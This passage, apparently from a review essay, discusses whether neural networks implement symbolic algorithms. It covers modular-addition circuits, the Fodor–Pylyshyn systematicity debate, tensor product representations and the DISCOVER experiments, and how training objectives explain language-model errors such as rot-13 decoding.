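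This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, though the shared description is loose. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave responds to an approximate coset, because they defined the term so broadly. They compare the scheme to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links that programmers can write with different data structures. But the scheme does not determine whether a given network multiplies coordinates or averages them.

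The shared scheme belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, not at the computational level where McCracken and colleagues place it, because it describes representations (circles) and steps (narrowing down the answer on each circle and combining the results). A computational description would say only that the networks add modulo *p* and why that suits their task, which no one disputed.

### The same disc in both networks

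In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), most of the same researchers downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined what reaches the neurons after the attention layer. If attention had carried out the Clock's multiplications, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle, whereas the pairs would fill a disc if it had only averaged. In both networks the pairs filled a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each.

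They then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, *a* and *b* in that pair were usually close together on the neuron's circle. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the two kinds of attention were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from networks that have no attention and receive the two embeddings side by side. Counting holes in the first layer's activations, which distinguishes a circle from a disc, gave a consistent result, with both kinds of attention mostly producing discs.

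Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that, for the networks and training methods they tried, the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. This claim about the steps networks carry out contradicts what Zhong and colleagues reported. Networks with the two kinds of attention still differ a little. When Moisescu-Pareja's group repeated the two measures from 2023 on every combination of inputs and answers, the results overlapped a good deal, but the measure based on small changes to the embeddings still partly separated the two kinds. With ordinary attention, some neurons also respond directly to *a* + *b*, so attention appears to do a small part of the multiplication.

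### Same at what level of detail?

Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side are harder to classify. They keep *a* and *b* separate, so the pairs form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count these networks as part of the same family because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. But flattening loses information, because nearly opposite pairs end up close to the centre of the disc, where they are hard to tell apart. On the torus they are as easy to tell apart as any others. Marr used errors to distinguish algorithms, and we would expect the disc and torus networks to make different errors if we added noise to their activations.

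Whether the networks match depends on which description we compare:

| Description | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention | Embeddings side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrows down the answer on several circles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Averages the two points first | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Uses one particular set of frequencies | Varies between training runs | Varies between training runs | Varies between training runs |

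Each row is compatible with several versions of the next, because different lower-level arrangements can carry out the same function or algorithm. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. All networks that solve the task count as the same on the first row, while two training runs of the same network usually count as different on the last.

We can say whether two networks run the same algorithm only after deciding how much detail counts, which means choosing a row. Once we choose one, whether the networks match is a fact about them, and researchers can be wrong about it, as Zhong and colleagues seem to have been about the third row. The choice of row depends on what we want to explain or predict. The second row is enough to explain why a few circles suffice even for a large *p*, but we need the third to predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong.

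The choice of labels matters too. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested an algorithm very different from the one for addition. Nguyen reordered the numbers before looking for circles.

In a smaller example with *p* = 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, so each number from 1 to 6 appears once. We can label each number with its exponent, so 2 gets the label 2 and 6 gets the label 3. Multiplying numbers modulo 7 is then the same as adding their labels modulo 6. For example, 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5, and the label of 5 is 2 + 3 = 5.

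None of the 512 neurons that Nguyen examined had a clear frequency with the numbers in their usual order, but 496 did with the new labels. Only four frequencies stood out in the embeddings. Nguyen concludes that the network runs the Clock on the new labels, and saw the same pattern for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs with *p* = 113. But a network that used the Pizza would also have circles and neurons with a single frequency, so most of this evidence does not distinguish between the two algorithms.

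### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these comparisons required someone to work out what the networks were doing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to compare two networks without first describing their algorithms. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every network that runs a given algorithm, so the test uses a sample. For each of the two networks, the researchers make variants that should run the same algorithm, for instance by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They measure how well a linear map can translate one network's activations into another's, and use this to check whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. If the two networks run the same algorithm, the other network should be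 closer about half the time, and the score is 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that start by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates or count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different algorithms that both start by sorting averaged 0.43, and pairs with one network that sorts and one that counts averaged 0.01. The intermediate score makes sense, because the sorting algorithms share their first step and differ afterwards.

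The researchers also compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a large one. Using the test requires knowing which parts of a model matter for the task, so researchers still have to find the circuit.

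It also requires choosing a level of detail. The researchers say that an explanation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that a definition of equivalence fails without one. A very coarse explanation has so many possible implementations that we learn little by comparing them.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

If two networks' circuits have few connections in common, that does not establish that the networks use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that even circuits found in a single network can share few connections and still implement the same mechanism. They used a standard program for finding circuits on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. For each model, they ran the program three times on words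 from each of four levels of frequency in the training data and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Those for rare words were larger, and circuits for different kinds of word had different connections, but connections that the program found only for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections found for most kinds of word recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between runs on rare and common words supported the same conclusion. Even repeated searches with the same kind of word found different circuits, probably because the models have redundant connections and the program selects only some of them.

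Whether researchers notice this depends on how they test the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the program had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit tested this way can look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it is with only the selected connections.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the text when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six of these models, separate experiments had confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points. The tests also treated each attention head as a single unit, so they would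 not have detected a head that uses different features for rare and common words.

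## Do neural networks merely implement symbolic algorithms?

The Clock and the Pizza work with points on a circle, which a network can encode directly in its activations. Researchers in traditional AI and cognitive science instead wrote algorithms in terms of *symbols*, discrete items such as words or digits that a program combines and rearranges according to rules. In the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers argued about whether neural networks were an alternative to symbolic algorithms or just another kind of machine for running them, and they drew on Marr's levels from early on.

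### Broadbent's objection

The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed that human memory is *distributed*, meaning that each memory is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many memories. The psychologist Donald Broadbent thought this was probably true but irrelevant to psychology. According to their reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985), he placed distributed memory at the implementational level and psychology at the computational level, so psychological experiments could not provide evidence for or against it.

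Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level. Two sorting programs can give the same result even though one takes far longer as the list grows. A computational description ignores this difference, but psychologists care about how long people take, what they find hard and how they perform under poor conditions. Rumelhart and McClelland meant their model to explain such things. Supporters of the *logogen* model, which gives each word its own detector, had the same aim, so the two models compete at the same level.

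Other critics based a better version of the objection on programming languages. A compiler translates compact instructions in a high-level language such as Pascal into assembly code, a long list of elementary machine operations. The critics argued that if a neural network is like assembly code, we could study the Pascal version instead. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that assembly code is sure to have an exact Pascal equivalent only if a compiler produced it from Pascal, and most possible assembly programs could not have come from Pascal. The brain was not compiled from a symbolic original, and neither is a trained network, because gradient descent adjusts its weights directly.

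They expected symbolic theories to be approximations, just as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. For example, supporters of the logogen model had to decide whether a word has one detector or three. In a distributed network, the patterns a word produces on different occasions can overlap to any degree, so there may be no whole number of detectors.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

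Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), that networks belong at the implementational level. They were criticising *connectionism*, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. Unlike Broadbent, they took psychology to be about representations and algorithms, but they thought the right ones were symbolic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn set two conditions for a symbolic system. Its complex representations must have simpler ones as parts, with the meaning of the whole depending on the parts and their arrangement. Its processes must also respond to that arrangement. For example, a machine could write "P" on a tape whenever "P and Q" appears there. This one rule takes it from "A and B" to "A", and works just as well when P and Q are long formulas. A simple network might instead have one node for "A and B" and a connection that excites another node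 for "A". The first node has no parts, although its label does, and the network needs another connection to get from "C and D" to "C".

Their argument against networks has six steps:

1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say one of these sentences and not the other, but no native speaker is in that position.
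3. The only good explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. A network either has representations and processes of this kind or lacks them.
5. If it lacks them, nothing about the network explains why the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think the other.
6. If it has them, it is a symbolic system, and describing it as a network only describes the implementation.

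Fodor and Pylyshyn would have accepted networks as a theory of implementation. But they thought such a theory might tell psychologists no more about thinking than biochemistry or quantum mechanics does, since these also describe processes that implement thought.

They also considered networks with one feature for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. These features distinguish the two thoughts, but if each is a single unit with no parts, they have no more in common with each other than with the feature "has a handle". A network could have one without the other, so thought would still be systematic only by accident.

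### Approximate symbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the idea that a network must either have symbolic structure or lack it. In his account, concepts correspond to patterns of activity over many units, while each unit stands for something finer-grained than a concept. He called descriptions in terms of these units *subsymbolic*. For example, Rumelhart and McClelland's network for putting English verbs into the past tense represents "go" as a pattern over many small features of sound, such as a rounded vowel with certain sounds on either side.

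Exact equations describe how the units affect one another, but there may be no exact rules for how patterns of activity affect one another. Smolensky hypothesised that no description of intuitive thought in terms of concepts can be complete, formal and precise at once. Any such description would have to leave out some of the behaviour, be loose or contain some errors. A novice who works through a physics problem by deliberately following rules step by step is close to a symbolic program, but an expert who just sees the answer is not.

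This hypothesis contradicts the claim that networks merely implement symbolic algorithms, because if they did, those algorithms would describe their behaviour exactly. Smolensky admitted that finding such algorithms would be "a genuine defeat" for the subsymbolic approach. Both sides were making claims about Marr's algorithmic level, but they disagreed about whether a coarse-grained description at that level could be exact. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that choosing smaller units does not settle this, because symbolic theorists also break concepts and speech sounds into features.

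### Is implementation irrelevant?

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They distinguished two versions of *level independence*, the thesis that we can explain one level without knowing the details of the level below. The modest version is that we can specify a program without specifying the machine. The stronger version is that the machine makes no difference to how the program runs. They called this version absurd and noted that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought so too.

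Chater and Oaksford's simplest example of how implementation constrains algorithms is speed. Neurons are slow, and some researchers had estimated that a mental process lasting less than a second can have only about 100 steps in sequence. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second, but adding them by counting up would take a million steps. If the estimate is even roughly right, the speed of neurons rules out counting up as the algorithm. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that nobody knows whether the firing of a neuron should count as a step. Chater and Oaksford replied that a limit 10 or 100 times higher would still exclude many algorithms.

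The errors a network makes after damage are another example. Many distributed networks represent things with similar meanings by similar patterns, so a network whose pattern for one fruit is damaged may name another, such as "apricot", instead of producing a random word or nothing. If a symbolic program gives each word an arbitrary code, we have no reason to expect this kind of mistake. Marr used errors to tell algorithms apart, but errors like these may come from the implementation.

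Even if Chater and Oaksford are right that "merely" is misleading, we still have to ask whether a network that handles language or arithmetic implements a symbolic algorithm at all.

### Storing two words and their order

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that nobody had seriously proposed a way to build structured representations into networks. Chater and Oaksford disputed this claim. Smolensky had presented one such proposal, the *tensor product representation*, in 1987.

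Suppose a network has to tell a boat house from a house boat, and it represents "boat" as the vector (1, 2) and "house" as (3, 1). If the network just adds the vectors, it gets (4, 3) for both phrases and loses the word order.

In a tensor product representation, the words are *fillers* and their positions are *roles*, and each role has its own vector. Let "first" be (1, 1) and "second" be (1, −1). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role, which produces a grid with two rows and two columns. We then add the grids:

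| | Boat house | House boat |
|---|---|---|
| First word and its role | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (3, 3) and (1, 1) |
| Second word and its role | (3, −3) and (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2) and (3, 1) | (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

The sums differ, and we can recover the words from them. To find the first word of "boat house", we multiply each row of the sum by (1, 1) entry by entry, add the products and halve the total. The rows give (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for "boat". Using (1, −1) instead gives (3, 1), the vector for the second word, "house".

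None of the four numbers in the sum belongs to "boat" alone, so examining one neuron at a time would not reveal the word. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex symbol to have parts, but they let various physical relations count as "part of", provided that the resulting structure affects what the system does. A sum might qualify if the network uses it.

### Replacing a network's encodings with an equation

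McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations without anyone building them in. Smolensky is one of the authors. They used the equation

*E* = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

where *E* is the encoding of a whole list or sentence, *f* is a filler, *r* is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication we used for "boat house". *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, because a network could store the same structure in any set of coordinates.

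Their method, called DISCOVER, is easiest to see in small networks that reverse a list of letters, such as Q M Z. The network's encoder turns the list into a vector, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. The researchers first guess the roles, such as each letter's position from the left. They then adjust the vectors for the letters and roles, along with *W* and *b*, until the equation's results are as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they give the decoder the equation's vectors for new lists and check whether it still gets the entire answer right.

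With positions counted from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. Counting only from the left worked badly, and so did giving every letter the same role, which ignores order. Having many adjustable numbers did not guarantee success. Identifying each letter by its neighbours required 729 roles but worked less well than counting from both ends, which required 21. In networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, giving every letter the same role worked well.

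The equation is much stricter than the alignment maps that can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. If the roles are positions from the left, for example, replacing Q with V must change the vector for Q M Z by exactly as much as it changes the vector for Q S. Yet across four kinds of network that copied, reversed or interleaved letters, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other.

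McCoy and colleagues then examined seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters: Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They looked at how each model encodes the full stop after a list of nouns or a sentence, since by that point the model has processed everything before it. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from this encoding, then gave it the encoding produced by the equation instead. The network reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from either encoding, and it reconstructed lists about equally well from both.

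For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order surprisingly fitted much better than roles based on grammar. Also surprisingly, the reconstructions were often more accurate with the equation's encodings than with the real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 96% with the equation's encodings and 71% with the real ones.

Because a separate network did the reconstruction, these results don't show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS, covering arithmetic, logic, code and language. The tasks included solving problems like 7 + −6 × 3, drawing conclusions from two premises, predicting what a short Python program returns, and turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers replaced the encodings of the input in all 25 layers they analysed, except the encodings of wording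 that was the same in every problem, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer.

The roles that worked best in this experiment described a token's place in the task, such as "adjective describing the object". Each token's encoding also had to include the tokens before it. With these roles, accuracy on all six tasks stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy, which was 76% for logic, 94% for passive sentences and above 96% for the other four.

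The researchers also edited parts of GPT-OSS's own encodings by subtracting the equation's vector for one filler in its role and adding the vector for another. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Another type of edit, such as moving "polite" to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", worked 98% of the time. Moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

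Editing a word's own encoding was usually enough to replace that word. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the encodings of other tokens, so GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

A final experiment addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry about separate features for John as the lover and John as the loved. While fitting the equation, the researchers left out certain combinations, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If a network encoded every combination separately, the fitted equation would contain no information about how it encoded the missing ones. For a list with three unfamiliar combinations, even good guessing would then give the right order only one time in six. The equation did much better for nearly every network, which suggests that these networks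 bind words to roles in a consistent way. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and an ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters.

### Symbols without symbolic steps

These experiments are good evidence that the networks have structured representations on these tasks. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also required processes that respond to structure, and DISCOVER provides less evidence of those. The edits show that GPT-OSS gives the correct answer for the new structure, but not how it computes that answer. The equation multiplies each number by a role and adds the results, but it never multiplies −6 by 3, so GPT-OSS still has to do that in the steps that the equation does not replace.

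Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, formally defines an algorithm as data, the operations allowed on them, and a graph that specifies which operations can follow which. A program implements the algorithm only if its steps correspond to steps in the graph. DISCOVER identifies how a network might hold the data but doesn't provide the graph.

Whether a network implements an algorithm also depends on how much detail the graph specifies. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder when it is divided by the smaller. A more detailed version specifies that each remainder is found by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the detailed version also implements the general one, but a program that finds remainders another way implements only the general one. A network could likewise implement a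 symbolic algorithm with a few large steps but carry out each step non-symbolically.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may add 36 and 59 by combining structured representations with associative processes. The model has to keep track of which digits belong to which number, but one of its two paths only estimates the total. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a similar combination. They doubted that it could explain coherent reasoning, and asked why anyone who accepted structured representations would not accept structured processes too.

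McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately symbolic, as Smolensky had proposed. They note that about 10% of their edits failed, whereas edits to a true symbol system should always work. They also think the separate network did better with the equation's encodings because the equation cleans up a structure that the language model implements imperfectly.

Neither result strongly favours this view over the alternatives. An edit can fail because the network is only approximately symbolic, but also because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or estimated the vectors badly. Fitting the equation removes whatever the chosen roles don't capture, whether noise or information that the language model uses for something else. The separate network only had to recover the words, so removing either might have helped it.

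Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of systematic thought also faces a difficulty. In an earlier study, Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. If the training sentences used "hedgehog" only as a subject, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may learn structured representations only for combinations they have encountered. Their own test does not rule this out, because they withheld combinations when fitting the equation, not when training the networks. If this is right, a network can have representations with the parts Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted and still lack the ability those parts were supposed to explain.

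### When there is no short description

Some connectionists go further than Smolensky and hold that symbolic theories are at best rough summaries, which McClelland and others have called "occasionally useful but often misleading". They can point out that a simple symbolic program could do every task in the DISCOVER experiments perfectly, whereas much of everyday language is less regular. The usual meaning of "kick the bucket" does not come from its parts, and the past tense of "go" does not follow the rule for "walk". Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network handled both regular and irregular verbs with a single mechanism without explicit rules, although Pinker and Prince argued that this mechanism did not fit how children learn.

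Even on a regular task, a network may use a graded method that resembles a symbolic one. For example, the network that closes Python lists averages brackets instead of counting them.

A more radical possibility is that a network has no algorithm much shorter than its own weights. We usually expect an algorithm to be a short description, like the schoolbook rule for addition, which takes a few lines and covers infinitely many sums. But a system need not have such a description, and a counting argument shows that most strings of data do not. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possible descriptions that are more than *k* bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can have one. For *k* = 20, that is less than one in a million. Rumelhart and McClelland's point about Pascal was similar, since short programs in a high-level language produce only a small fraction of all possible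 machine programs.

However, training fits a network's weights to data with many regularities, so the weights are not random strings. Many different sets of weights also produce the same behaviour. For both reasons, a description of the behaviour could be far shorter than the file of weights. The counting argument shows that a network might lack a short algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that a particular trained network lacks one.

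DISCOVER doesn't settle this either. Its equation fits on one line, but the researchers had to fit a separate set of vectors for each layer and task, or 150 sets for the GPT-OSS experiment. They also chose narrow tasks. The arithmetic problems combine three whole numbers from −9 to 9 in one of two patterns, so there are at most 2 × 19³ = 13,718 of them. A table of answers would also be a short description of this behaviour, although it would not predict the effects of the edits. It is much easier to show that part of a model's behaviour has a short description than to show that the whole model does.

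### What would separate the views?

It would be useful to measure how much more accurate descriptions of a network become as we allow them to be longer. If the network implements a symbolic algorithm, a short description should be almost perfectly accurate, even on new kinds of input. If Smolensky is right, a short description should be accurate most of the time, but removing the remaining errors should require much more detail. If the network has no short algorithm, even a fairly accurate description of its behaviour across many tasks should be nearly as long as the weights.

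Researchers could also test whether the differences between a model's encodings and the equation's are noise. They could replace the model's encodings with the equation's while the model processes ordinary text, with its idioms and half-regular patterns, instead of problems chosen for their structure. If the model predicts the next word at least as well, the differences were probably noise. If it predicts worse even with good roles, the model was using something that the symbolic description leaves out. McCoy and colleagues take this possibility seriously because such differences might help models combine strict rules with statistical judgement. The test would first require a version of DISCOVER that finds roles by itself, since nobody can write down the roles for all of English.

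The pattern of errors would also help decide between the subsymbolic view and Fodor and Pylyshyn's. We know when and why Newton's mechanics stops working, and a subsymbolic theory should likewise predict where a symbolic description will fail, for example on rare words or on words whose vectors are close together. If the failures instead look random, or disappear when researchers correct the roles, Fodor and Pylyshyn's view becomes more plausible.

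Smolensky's view also implies that networks should become more like symbol systems as they approach some limit. McCoy and colleagues do not say whether this limit involves more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise. Until someone specifies the limit, it is hard to say what result would count against the view. Training is the easiest to check, because researchers could repeat the edits on copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They could also keep certain words out of certain roles in the training data, then test whether the model gets better at using words in new roles as the edits become more successful.

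## What can the training objective explain about a network's behaviour?

Because people choose a network's training objective, we can work out the best possible solution and check whether the network behaves like it, without examining its activations.

The psychologist John Anderson introduced this approach to studying the human mind in 1990 and called it *rational analysis*. He lists six steps in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*. Researchers specify the system's goals, model its environment, make as few assumptions as possible about computational limits, derive the best behaviour, and compare it with experimental results. If the predictions fail, they revise their assumptions and try again. The result is a *normative account*, which explains behaviour as the best, or nearly best, solution to the problem the system faces.

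Anderson treats remembering, for instance, as a search like a library's search for a book. Let *p* be the probability that a person needs a particular memory now. The best policy is to try the most probable memories first and stop when

*p* × (cost of missing a needed memory) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of retrieving a useless one)

If missing a useful memory is nine times as bad as retrieving a useless one, the search should stop once *p*, the probability that the next memory is useful, falls below 0.1. Anderson estimated *p* with a model of how past library loans predict future ones, and derived from it how recall improves with practice and fades with time. Some mechanism in the brain must carry out the search, but the analysis does not identify it. Researchers look for clues to the mechanism in cases where people's recall departs from the ideal.

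### The ideal next-token predictor

For next-token prediction, we can write down the ideal solution for the training text. Suppose a phrase occurs ten times, followed by "tea" seven times and by "coffee" three times. A model's average error is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the error to 0.76. In general, the ideal is

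*P*(next token | context) = (times the token follows the context) / (times the context occurs)

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared this ideal with the predictions of the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The sample was balanced between short and long contexts and between rare and common ones. The predictions matched the ideal almost perfectly on 20% of the sample, and the match generally improved with larger models and more training. The predictions differed greatly from the ideal on many other contexts.

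The formula also doesn't cover contexts that never occur in the training text, which include most long prompts. We need a further argument to predict what a model will do in those contexts.

### Why improbable answers should be harder

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is also called autoregression. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training should make them do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

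One of their tasks is to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. For an input *x* and a possible output *y*, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) *P*(*y*) / *P*(*x*)

Since *P*(*x*) is the same for every output, the best output is the one with the highest *P*(*x* | *y*) *P*(*y*). Here *P*(*x* | *y*) measures how well the output fits the coded letters, and *P*(*y*) measures how probable the output is as text, whatever the input.

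If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to wrong answers. Suppose the message is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", where "come" would be a much more likely word than "code". With some invented numbers:

| | "code" (correct) | "come" |
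|---|---|---|
| Fit with the coded letters | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Probability as text | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.006 |

The wrong word scores higher, although it fits the letters far worse. If the model learned the cipher well enough to reduce 0.02 to 0.001, the correct word would score higher.

McCoy and colleagues argue at Marr's computational level, and their argument would apply to any imperfect system that solves the same problem. They do not claim that a model calculates these two factors.

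### What GPT-4 did in 2023

GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

The errors also went in the predicted direction. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in a sentence with a similar but unlikely one, GPT-4 wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. For example, it decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" with "own" instead of "owl".

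Rot-13 is an unusually good control because it shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when decoding probable sentences and 21% of the time when encoding them. Decoding produces ordinary English, which suggests that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. In a large collection of web text, the phrase "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, and the phrases "ascending order" and "descending order" were about equally common.

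But this second prediction does not follow from the ideal solution, because a perfect predictor would sort equally well in both directions, just as it would decode every message. The objective explains which way a model will err if it has not fully learned a task, but how much it errs depends on what it has learned.

Some errors give evidence about the algorithm. GPT-4 decoded "the independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia" as "the impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis". A procedure that decoded each letter separately would be more likely to produce misspellings than other real words, so GPT-4 was probably guessing whole words from partial information about their letters. With a rarer cipher, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into a sentence about a decryption and a programming language. "Decryption" is less common than "decision", so the probability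 of the output can't explain this error. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to the mention of a cipher in the instructions.

### Training for more than prediction

Post-training changes the objective, so the ideal solution changes too. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes out its steps before it answers, and developers reward correct answers. In a common version, they also penalise the model for moving away from its pre-trained probabilities. If the pre-trained model gave answer *y* a probability of π₀(*y*), the reward is *r*(*y*) and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal probability π(*y*) is proportional to

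π₀(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β)

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a strong penalty (β = 0.5), a right answer that started with a probability of 20% ends at 65%, but one that started at 2% reaches only 13%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), both end above 99%. So the original probabilities should still affect the result under a strong penalty but have almost no effect under a weak one, at least on the kinds of problem that developers reward. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* establishes a one-to-one correspondence between next-token predictors and models of this general form, so a next-token predictor can in principle represent such a solution.

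Training may not reach that solution. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that weights the model's own attempts by their reward, then makes the highly weighted attempts more probable. With this method, a model learns little from a problem it almost never answers correctly.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model optimized for reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on it. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more reasoning tokens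 for the second letters. But when sorting harder lists, in which every word began with "i", it was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

These results are consistent with a model shaped by both objectives, but OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so nobody outside the company can say whether the formula above describes it. The scores are also two years old and do not show how accurate current models are.

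More recent evidence on deterministic tasks is less direct. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on strings of 1,000 letters that repeat a short pattern of a's and b's, with some letters flipped at random. A flipped letter is improbable given the pattern, so McCoy and colleagues' argument predicts mistakes there. But a model could also make mistakes because it loses its place in a long, repetitive string.

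### Testing judgements against the laws of probability

The evidence that GPT-4's judgements break the rules of probability comes from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, who asked it and three other models for the probabilities of related events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

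*P*(A) + *P*(B but not A) − *P*(A or B) = 0

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.42 for rain, 0.26 for cold without rain, and 0.58 for rain or cold. The first two should add up to the third, but 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10, so the answers are incoherent.

All four models made errors with a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. The results were near zero for equations with as many added as subtracted terms, positive for those with one extra added term, and larger still for those with two. Zhu and Griffiths explain this pattern with the *Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of human judgement. According to the theory, a person imagines *N* random cases, counts those in which the event occurs, and pulls the result towards one half. If θ is the underlying probability, the average answer is

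(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

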